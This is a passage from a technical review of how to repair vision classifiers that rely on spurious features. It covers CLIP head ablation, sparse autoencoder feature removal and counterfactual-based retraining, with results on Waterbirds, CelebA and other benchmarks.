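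Training both parts together encourages leakage, since any information in the concept scores that helps predict the label lowers the loss. A penalty on large weights would discourage the combination in the example, but it would be less effective against a stronger leak, which needs smaller weights. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes small differences like the one in the example, but it also discards the network's uncertainty about a concept. Rounding also doesn't help if water in the image leads the network to give a high score for webbed feet to a bird whose feet are hidden.

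## Does taking CLIP apart into heads and features make it more robust?

Editing parts of CLIP can make it rely less on the background. In the best case, switching off some of its attention heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 25 points without training. The gain varies a lot between models, and similar edits barely helped on real photographs. Sparse autoencoders split the representation more finely, but their gains on Waterbirds have been smaller.

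CLIP suits this kind of repair because its images and captions share one vector space, so researchers can describe its parts in words.

### The image vector as a sum

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer (ViT) as the image encoder. The transformer keeps a vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the image vector. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes its own weighted average of the patches. A small network called an MLP then processes the result. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so the final image vector is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it as

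$$v = Pz_0 + \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h} + \sum_l P m^l, \qquad c^{l,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting value, $m^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $P$ maps everything into the space shared with captions. Head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes $c^{l,h}$, which depends on the head's attention weight $\alpha_i$ for patch $i$, that patch's vector $z_i$ from the previous layer, and the head's matrix $W$.

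CLIP compares images with captions by a dot product, so the similarity score is also a sum with one term per head. Suppose an image shows a landbird in front of a lake. A head that responds to the bird adds −0.02 to the waterbird similarity minus the landbird similarity, a head that responds to the location adds +0.03, and the other terms cancel. The total is +0.01, so with $\beta = 100$ CLIP gives "waterbird" a probability of 73%.

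Mean ablation switches off a head by replacing its output with the average of that output over many images. If the location head's average is zero, the total becomes −0.02 and the probability falls to 12%. The head now adds the same amount to every image's total, so it no longer helps distinguish a lake from a forest.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with its average across images, to find out which parts of CLIP matter. In ViT-L, a large CLIP model, replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same for every attention layer except the last four also caused little loss, which left 64 heads to examine. The method measures only what a part adds directly to the image vector, so it misses how early layers affect the output by changing what later layers receive.

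### Describing heads in words

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced, describes each head in four steps:

1. Record the head's output for many images, and compute CLIP's text vectors for 3,498 short image descriptions generated with ChatGPT.
2. Take the dot product of each description with each output, and choose the description whose products vary most across the images.
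3. Remove that description's direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until the head has enough descriptions.

The researchers replaced each late head's output with the part that its 60 descriptions could express and mean-ablated everything else. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.8%, so the descriptions capture most of what the model uses for that task.

Some heads have an obvious theme. The first three descriptions for one head are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and those for another are photographs from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads are hard to summarise, such as one whose first descriptions include a police car, Laos and an alpine chalet.

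### Switching off the location heads

For Waterbirds, the researchers read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to represent locations, and mean-ablated them. They didn't need labelled Waterbirds images to choose the heads, but they had to know that the background was the problem. The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after the ablation for three sizes of CLIP.

| Group (2023) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
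|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |
| Landbird on water | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |

Ablation raised accuracy in both minority groups for all three models. In ViT-L, accuracy on landbirds had been 47 points higher on land than on water, and ablation reduced that gap to 22 points, so about half of the background's effect remained. After ablation, ViT-H, the largest model, still mistook 38% of waterbirds on water for landbirds, and the background can't explain those mistakes.

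Part of the gain may be unrelated to location. As a control, the researchers switched off ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy reached 57.7% for ViT-L, ten points above the unedited model. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) likewise found that removing a single unhelpful head could raise CLIP's recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%. Switching off the location heads still gave higher accuracy than the best random trial, by 15 points in ViT-L but only about 5 in ViT-B and 6 in ViT-H.

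Random heads would be a fairer control if they came from the same layers as the chosen ones, since late heads have larger direct effects. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) draws random heads this way ten times, with different random seeds. It uses mean ablation to check that a head carries demographic information, and does not propose it as a repair.

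### Finding heads from right and wrong answers

With TextSpan, a person chooses the heads, and different people may choose differently. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and got a worst-group accuracy of 61.8% for ViT-L, compared with 72.9% in the original. Their unedited model's accuracy, 44.5%, was also lower than the original's, so a different choice of heads may not explain the whole difference.

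Locate-Then-Correct (LTC) chooses heads automatically from minority-group images. For each image, it ranks heads by how much they contribute to the difference between the two class scores. It then labels a head spurious if it ranks first more often when CLIP is wrong than when CLIP is right, and useful if the reverse is true.

LTC mean-ablates the spurious heads and amplifies the useful ones. For the amplification, a language model lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the difference between each pair of text vectors gives a direction $u$. LTC changes a useful head's output $z$ to

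$$z + \frac{z\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

which doubles its component along $u$. The table separates the two edits.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (2025) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| LTC, ablation only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| LTC, amplification only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| LTC, both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both edits on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
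| Amplification of the whole image vector | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |

Most of the gain comes from amplifying the evidence about the bird, especially in ViT-L, where amplification alone adds 28 points and ablation alone adds 7. Choosing the right heads matters, because applying the same amplification to the whole image vector doesn't help, and editing random heads hurts performance.

LTC uses group labels on validation images to find the heads. When backgrounds predicted by CLIP replaced these labels, worst-group accuracy was about the same or slightly higher for the two larger models, but fell to 61.8% for ViT-B.

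Simpler methods can come close to LTC's results. Ortho-Cali, which edits only the caption vectors, reached 73.3% with ViT-L but only 18.1% with ViT-H. Yeo and colleagues also trained a small two-layer classifier on CLIP's image vectors, giving extra weight to minority images as in Just Train Twice. It reached 81.6% with ViT-L and 85.7% with ViT-H, well above the training-free version of LTC. Adding LTC's edits to that classifier raised these figures to 89.6% and 89.1%, so head editing can improve on ordinary reweighting.

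LTC can also work when the spurious feature isn't confined to a separate part of the picture. Yeo and colleagues tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of people at work and looked at the ten occupations where its accuracy differed most between men and women. For ViT-L, LTC reduced the average difference from 54.7 to 18.0 points. Ablation alone reduced it only to 43.7, so most of the reduction again came from amplification.

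The gains nearly disappeared on CounterAnimal, the dataset of real animal photographs. LTC, using the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds, raised accuracy on the hard photographs by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ablating TextSpan's heads lowered it by 1.3 to 3.6 points. CLIP had to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes in this test, and a head that responds to scenery may also help tell similar animals apart. The paper reports a smaller gap between easy and hard photographs after LTC, but it seems to use the unedited model's accuracy on the easy ones, so the gap doesn't show whether the edit changed accuracy there.

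### Heads that connect the background to the bird

Some of the heads that LTC removes may not represent the background itself. To find heads that do, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP name the background and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. Switching off those heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background far more than switching off the heads LTC had chosen for the bird task.

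They then asked CLIP to name the bird and the background together, with captions such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Removing LTC's heads again had little effect. Yeo and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the association of a background with a class of bird, rather than the bird and the background separately. Consistent with this, both bird words and background words scored high when they measured which words in an image's caption best matched the heads' output.

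If they are right, removing the association is a more precise repair than removing the location heads, because CLIP can still recognise a lake when a task requires it. But removing a few heads may have made little difference in the ablations because other heads carry the same information about birds and backgrounds. The researchers also found no such separation for gender, where the same heads carried both gender and its link to occupations.

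A single attention head may matter little to a classifier. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a medical classifier with a head that put 34.6% of its attention on written annotations in 62% of clinical chest X-rays. Two interventions confirmed that the annotations attracted its attention. Yet switching the head off made no significant difference between its effects on X-rays with annotations and on normal ones (p = 0.34, with 200 images), and a second classifier gave the same null result. The paper attributes this to transformers spreading information over several heads. An attention map can therefore show that a head attends to an annotation without showing that the diagnosis depends on the annotation.

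Researchers can also edit parts smaller than a head. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks CLIP's weights into directions called singular vectors, uses no images to label them with concepts, and sets the strength of the background-related ones to zero. It reports better overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can remove more than the unwanted feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

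$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $n_j$ is a direction of length 1, $f_j(x)$ says how strongly that feature is present, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero, usually by minimising

$$\|\epsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

The training images need no labels. A person can look at the images that activate a feature most, decide that it stands for water, and set $f_j$ to zero.

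Setting an SAE feature to zero differs from projecting out a concept activation vector. Suppose the bird direction is (1, 0) and the water direction is (0.6, 0.8). An image with 0.5 of the bird feature and 1 of the water feature has the representation (1.1, 0.8). Setting the water feature to zero leaves (0.5, 0), which is the intact bird feature. Projecting out the water direction leaves (0.32, −0.24), which loses part of the bird feature because the two directions overlap. The SAE has this advantage only if it separates the features correctly. If its water feature includes part of the bird feature, setting it to zero removes that part too.

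### Setting spurious features to zero

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on each layer of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. The SAEs rewrite vectors of 768 numbers as 49,152 possible features. To choose which ones to remove, the researchers split the training images into those with the spurious attribute ($D_A$) and those without it ($D_{\bar A}$). They selected every feature whose average activation was higher in the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

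$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)] + \tau$$

They tried many thresholds on the validation set, one layer at a time, then evaluated the chosen edits on the test set. A strict rule required the threshold to give the best overall and worst-group accuracy, while a relaxed rule allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4% if the worst group gained.

In the paper's CelebA task, the label is gender and the spurious feature is blond hair, the reverse of the usual version. The table gives the best result across all layers and SAEs.

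| Features set to zero (2025) | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| SAE features, strict | 81.11% | 93.61% | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| SAE features, relaxed | 86.67% | 94.72% | 36.60% | 70.07% |
| Neurons, strict | 78.89% | 92.78% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 93.47% | 22.43% | 68.81% |

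The strict gains come from only a few more photographs being classified correctly. If CelebA's worst group has 180 images, as the percentages suggest, the rise to 81.11% is six more correct answers. The Waterbirds gain is 14 more out of 642. These gains are also the best of 58 results for CelebA and 36 for Waterbirds, so they are larger than we should expect from a single edit chosen in advance.

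Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Under the strict rule, removing random SAE features never raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline. Under the relaxed rule, it raised the number of correctly classified photographs in the worst group by at most two, on CelebA. The gains under the relaxed rule are more impressive, at least on CelebA, where overall accuracy also rose. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of 36.6% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

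SAE features did better than neurons on both datasets. But the neuron results on Waterbirds were identical to the baseline in all 12 layers under both rules, which suggests that the search removed no neurons. The same happened under the strict rule with an SAE trained on Waterbirds images. All the gains on Waterbirds under the strict rule came from an SAE trained on ImageNet.

For layer 2 on Waterbirds, the paper's main table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%. This is misleading because the full results show that the two figures come from different SAEs. The SAE with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

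We can't compare these percentages directly with those for networks trained on the two datasets, because this experiment used CLIP zero-shot. This small model also starts from a much lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than the larger ones that Gandelsman and colleagues edited. The method also needs labels for the spurious attribute to select features, and group labels to choose thresholds. With the same labels, a developer could instead retrain the last layer on balanced groups (DFR).

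### Why the text features were easier to remove

The selection rule may explain why the Waterbirds gains were so small, because it has the same weakness as a pattern CAV on skewed data. In the usual training set, a feature that is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird averages 0.85 on images with water and 0.02 on images with land, a difference of 0.83. A perfect water feature averages 1 and 0, a difference of 1. Any threshold below 0.83 selects both features, so the edit removes the core bird feature along with the spurious water feature.

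Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, on typographic attacks, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class on a picture to mislead CLIP. The researchers added text to ImageNet photographs and compared each set's average activations with those for the same photographs without text, so only the text differed. They then removed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary.

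The SAE-based defence raised accuracy on three sets of attacked photographs from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. A competing defence, which learns an extra token to put before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. Combining the two gave 73%, 67% and 88%. This is the paper's clearest success for SAEs, and it concerns a real weakness of CLIP, which also matched garbage trucks by the text of a logo.

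Joseph and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between datasets. Backgrounds may be easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and local features such as blond hair may be easiest to separate in later layers. The best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA, which fits this explanation, but two datasets are not much evidence.

### Do SAE features beat simpler ones?

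An SAE feature can have a clear and useful meaning. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features in CLIP for details such as a blue jay's blue feathers. Changing such features altered bird classifications in predictable ways, which is better evidence of what they represent than a set of similar-looking images. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 features to describe biases in a dataset. Because an SAE learns its features without labels, this approach could in principle reveal a correlation that nobody suspected. Joseph and colleagues' experiments don't test that, since they started from a known attribute.

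Many features are much less clear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared Joseph and colleagues' SAEs with copies whose weights were random. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearly easier to interpret, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. Layer 5 gave the best relaxed result on Waterbirds and layer 7 tied for the best strict result on CelebA, so an edit can help even when many of the layer's features are hard to interpret.

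The same paper tested SAEs on a language model, including one with a frozen dictionary. A classifier limited to five features was 77% accurate with the frozen dictionary and 85% accurate with the fully trained one. Good classification from SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found meaningful concepts.

Sparsity can also discard useful information. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that a linear classifier on very sparse SAEs was more accurate without the SAEs' activation function, which sets most features to zero. Without it, the features are just weighted sums of the original representation.

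*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the SAE in a simpler way. It selects relevant features, then uses the encoder's weights to project out the unwanted attribute, instead of zeroing features and rebuilding the representation. It reports large gains in fairness without loss of task accuracy. *SwordBench*, which compares ways of editing image representations, concludes from its CounterAnimal results that being able to detect a concept is not enough to remove its influence.

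Joseph and colleagues' controls leave out the most direct alternative, a single linear direction fitted to the same attribute labels and projected out at the same layer. Without that comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement could come from the labels rather than the SAE's dictionary.

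## Can explanations supply the training images that were missing?

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need images from the minority groups, and they work poorly when there are only a few. A counterfactual explanation is an image, so developers can add it to the training set. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its counterfactuals will often show birds on backgrounds where they rarely appear in the training data. Adding these images can improve a classifier a lot when data are scarce and badly skewed. But methods that generate similar images with little or no explanation of the classifier also do well on the usual benchmarks.

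### Changing an image until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed, realistic version of an image for which the classifier gives a different answer. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for one as

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde x) < 0, \quad \tilde x \in \mathcal M$$

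Here $f$ is a score that is positive for the original answer, $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic images. If the search were not restricted to $\mathcal M$, it would usually find an adversarial example.

A diffusion model can keep the image realistic. It is a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, so it has learned what images of a certain kind look like. Bender and colleagues' method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), uses one as follows:

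1. Train a copy of the classifier whose score changes more smoothly as the image changes.
2. Add noise to the image, let the diffusion model remove it, and compute the gradient of the copy's score back through the diffusion model. This suppresses changes that would look unrealistic.
3. Change the image slightly to lower the score.
4. Restore the original pixels in some regions, to keep the change small, and block changes that an earlier counterfactual for this image already used.
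5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier changes its answer.

SCE also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing one feature at a time. Suppose a smile detector's score rises by 1 for each unit of change in the mouth and by 3 for each unit of change in a watermark, and the score has to rise by 3. Minimising the sum of squared changes gives 0.3 units of change in the mouth and 0.9 in the watermark. Minimising the sum of absolute changes gives 1 unit in the watermark and none in the mouth, which is much easier to interpret.

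Delzer and Bender added a watermark to CelebA faces and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. One counterfactual image changed the network's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, while the mouth stayed the same. They call this a false counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling, whereas a true one changes the mouth. A heatmap might also highlight the watermark, but the counterfactual shows that making it bolder is enough to change the prediction.

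Some counterfactual methods mostly produce adversarial examples. On Camelyon17, an older method called ACE changed the network's answer for 56.5% of images, but only 29.2% of these altered images also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the first. SCE changed the first network's answer for 53.0% of images, and all of these altered images changed the second network's answer too.

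### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses these images to retrain the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give this procedure:

1. For each training image with label $y$, generate a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to another class.
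2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who judges whether the true class has changed. The teacher can be a person or a trusted model.
3. If the class hasn't changed, add the counterfactual to the training set with the original label $y$.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

As described in the paper's text, the method also adds true counterfactuals under their new label, but the formal algorithm omits this step. Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because they usually belong to a majority group and would add to the imbalance.

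False counterfactuals add images to the minority groups because they change the spurious feature but not the core feature. In a dataset of 1,000 faces, half of them smiling, where 98% of each class has the usual watermark for that class, each majority group has 490 images and each minority group has 10. If the classifier relies only on the watermark, a counterfactual for an unsmiling face with a faint watermark (a majority image) is an unsmiling face with a bold one (a minority image). If the method succeeds on every majority image, each minority group grows from 10 images to 500.

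This can work even if the minority groups are empty, because the new images are made from majority-group images. The generator only has to put a bold watermark on an unsmiling face, and the training set contains each of these separately. Group DRO, last-layer retraining (DFR) and the ClArC methods can't be used when the minority groups are empty.

An adversarial example also counts as false, since the true class hasn't changed. But it is nearly a copy of the original image, so adding it only enlarges the majority group. This may be why CFKD with ACE left accuracy on Camelyon17 unchanged at 55.3%.

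CFKD also needs a way to choose the best version of the classifier. Validation accuracy is misleading if the validation images have the same spurious correlation, and CFKD has no group labels from which to compute a better score. Bender and colleagues therefore use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher accepts as true. A rising value suggests that the classifier increasingly relies on features the teacher considers valid. However, the score covers only features that the counterfactual method can change, so it can miss a shortcut.

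### Results on five datasets

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with other repairs on five datasets. In the first, Square, the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. The second contains the watermarked faces, and the next two are versions of CelebA's hair-colour task and Camelyon17. For these four, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the correlation between label and spurious feature to 0.96. The fifth contains 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles. The label is the follicle's stage of development, which depends on its layers of cells, and the spurious feature is its size.

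The table gives average group accuracy. DiffAug adds random variations from the same diffusion model that CFKD uses.

| Dataset (2025) | No correction | DiffAug | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Watermark | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
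| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was best on four of the five datasets, and Delzer and Bender's later comparison also favours it. Its lead is large on the two datasets with planted faults, but only 1.6 points on the blond-hair dataset. The lead also shrinks when the starting network is stronger. On Camelyon17, CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points with a small network trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points with UNI, a large pretrained pathology model.

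Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But the teacher in most of these experiments was a network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation, and its judgments may be more useful than group labels. A developer who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. The network was a substitute for a human expert, and the researchers tested a human teacher only on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human's judgments improved the classifier, though less than the network's did.

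CFKD still worked on Square and on the watermarked faces when the minority groups were empty. It also improved classifiers when the data had no spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this improvement to CFKD removing other, unknown confounders. Another possibility is that the classifier learned from the teacher's larger dataset.

### Training on the wrong label

CFKD gives a false counterfactual its original label. Sadiku and colleagues do the reverse, and label each counterfactual with the class the first network was steered towards. They use a density estimate instead of a diffusion model to keep images plausible. For an image $x$ and a target label $\tilde y$, they look for the $x'$ that minimises

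$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x', \tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x', \tilde y) + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_0$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the first network predict $\tilde y$. The third favours images that resemble the target class, as measured by the estimated density $\hat q$, and the last limits how many values change. The target labels are random, so the original bird and background no longer predict the label, and a new network trained on these images has to learn from the changes.

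The researchers tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels. For comparison, they trained other networks on adversarial examples labelled the same way.

| Training images (Waterbirds, 2025) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.0% | 61.7% |
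| Counterfactuals without the plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ordinary training, without group labels. The resulting accuracy is still far below the roughly 90% that Group DRO and DFR reach. On SpuCoAnimals, where big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs indoors, the paper claims that the counterfactuals work better than adversarial examples, but not that they work better than ordinary training.

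Sadiku and colleagues propose that the plausibility term steers the changes towards meaningful features of the target class, such as parts of a bird, and they show heatmaps whose focus moves from the background to the animal. This explanation is incomplete because the first network relies on the background and most waterbirds in training are on water, so a plausible change towards "waterbird" could just as well add water. Heatmaps are also weak evidence of what a network uses. The paper magnifies the changes 40 times to make them visible, so a person could hardly use these counterfactuals as explanations.

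### Does the explanation matter, or only the extra images?

Adding more images does not seem to be enough on its own. DiffAug, which adds random variations generated by the same diffusion model, made no difference on three of the five datasets, presumably because those variations rarely put an image in a minority group.

Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the additional data. But a random teacher adds wrong labels, so this test mainly shows that wrong labels do harm. A better control would generate minority images without using the classifier and label them correctly.

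Two other methods come close to that control. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) introduces diffusion-driven balancing, which changes the core feature and keeps the background. The method picks images with a low loss, which mostly belong to majority groups. It finds the animal or the hair with a segmentation model, then uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to replace it with its counterpart from the other class. For example, a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest, with the label "waterbird".

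The method uses an explanation only to filter the results. It discards an image if the classifier still gives the old label too high a probability, or if integrated gradients show that the new object contributes too little to the new label.

| Worst-group accuracy (2025) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Balancing, no filter | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
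| Balancing, with filter | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the images. The filter adds 0.6 to 4.1 points, and part of that comes from the check on probabilities, which isn't an explanation method.

Yadav and colleagues generate new training images without using explanations. They keep the bird and use the image generator FLUX to fill in four new backgrounds, two with water and two with land. The roughly 1,000 waterbirds on water can therefore yield about 2,000 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 originals. In a first training stage, the network learns to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds. It is then trained with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the full method hardly beats Group DRO alone, and without the first stage it does slightly worse (89.6%), so the new backgrounds seem to add little there if group labels are available. On MetaShift, the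 full method reaches 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for Group DRO.

These results don't allow a direct comparison with CFKD, which Bender and colleagues did not test on Waterbirds.

| Method | What changes in the image | Group labels used | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKD | whatever changes the classifier's answer | none, but a teacher judges every image | ResNet-18 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | whatever changes the classifier's answer | none | pretrained ResNet-50 |
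| Diffusion-driven balancing | the core feature | validation | pretrained ResNet-50 |
| Generative randomisation (Yadav and colleagues) | the background | training and validation | pretrained ResNet-50 |

Reported figures for the same method also vary. Yadav and colleagues list 88.4% on Waterbirds for diffusion-driven balancing, almost five percentage points lower than its inventors report.

The evidence so far suggests that the improvement comes from training on the new images, and that the explanation helps decide which images to make. Someone who already knows that the classifier relies on the background can write prompts for new backgrounds. CFKD's advantage is that nobody has to name the spurious feature in advance, as long as the teacher can recognise the true class.

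### Costs, many classes and the generator

CFKD takes a lot of computation because each counterfactual requires many steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the diffusion model. A human teacher would also have to judge about a thousand images in every round of the experiments above. Diffusion-driven balancing needs no such judgments, and generating its images took one hour for Waterbirds and five for CelebA on one A100 GPU.

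The number of counterfactuals needed grows with the number of classes, because each one steers an image towards one particular class. For 1,000 images, each round needs 1,000 counterfactuals with two classes, but covering every possible change would take 9,000 with ten classes and 999,000 with ImageNet's thousand. Delzer and Bender warn that this could quickly become infeasible.

The generator can also hide the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. A diffusion model trained on the same skewed images has rarely or never seen the missing combinations, so it may treat them as unrealistic. When it makes the watermark bolder, it might also turn up the corners of the mouth. The teacher would then accept the counterfactual as true, and feedback accuracy would rise even though the classifier still relied on the watermark. This is less likely when the two features occupy separate parts of the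 image, as in Square and the watermarked faces, than with hair colour and gender.

Large web collections contain more combinations, but generators trained on them fail in other ways. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to turn 400 MetaShift dogs into cats, their filter rejected 299 of the results, often because the dog in the original photograph was very small or missing. On CelebA, the segmentation model had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wearing hats.

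## Do repairs guided by interpretability beat repairs that are not?

Repairs guided by interpretability did better in one direct comparison, in which most of the minority groups had only eight training images. CFKD, which generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training set, had a much higher average group accuracy than Group DRO and last-layer retraining (DFR). But CFKD used a judge trained on balanced data, and DFR and Group DRO had few minority-group images to learn from. On Waterbirds and CelebA, which have larger minority groups, repairs guided by interpretability do about as well as the others or slightly worse.

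### Nine small, skewed settings

Delzer and Bender published the comparison in April 2026, using the five datasets from the CFKD experiments above: Squares, watermarked faces, blond hair, Camelyon17 and follicles. They made two versions of each of the first four. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has the usual value of the spurious feature, so two of the four groups are rare. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed and the other is split evenly, so one group is rare. The spurious feature alone would give the right label for 98% of the symmetric images but only 74% of the asymmetric ones, so training on the asymmetric version should favor the core feature more.

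Each of these eight settings has 1,000 images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. The ninth, the follicle dataset, has 93 training images in its smallest group.

For each setting, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every repair to it. Before any repair, the network classified every training image correctly in seven of the nine settings, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was as low as 1%.

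Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels. The last three rows are means computed from the other rows.

| Setting (2026) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1; 1.8 | 52.1; 4.8 | 61.3; 50.3 | 78.6; 37.3 | 79.6; 53.6 | 94.5; 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1; 12.0 | 73.9; 50.0 | 77.1; 58.8 | 85.2; 63.0 | 92.4; 81.0 | 91.5; 78.0 |
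| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3; 7.3 | 57.5; 34.1 | 56.3; 4.8 | 65.9; 27.6 | 68.7; 32.6 | 79.6; 51.2 |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4; 1.0 | 58.2; 1.5 | 64.0; 42.7 | 65.6; 14.3 | 80.5; 65.4 | 86.6; 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7; 38.2 | 73.1; 35.8 | 73.0; 39.4 | 74.4; 38.8 | 74.5; 55.8 | 79.1; 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2; 40.6 | 76.9; 41.8 | 77.2; 43.0 | 77.1; 55.8 | 78.6; 66.1 | 87.2; 67.9 |
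| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3; 9.2 | 63.2; 23.0 | 72.6; 53.9 | 72.1; 62.6 | 81.3; 68.7 | 78.7; 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4; 42.1 | 81.8; 60.5 | 81.0; 75.6 | 81.5; 65.3 | 75.1; 54.9 | 75.4; 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5; 48.1 | 82.7; 70.8 | 79.2; 66.7 | 76.6; 66.7 | 79.8; 66.7 | 83.9; 66.7 |
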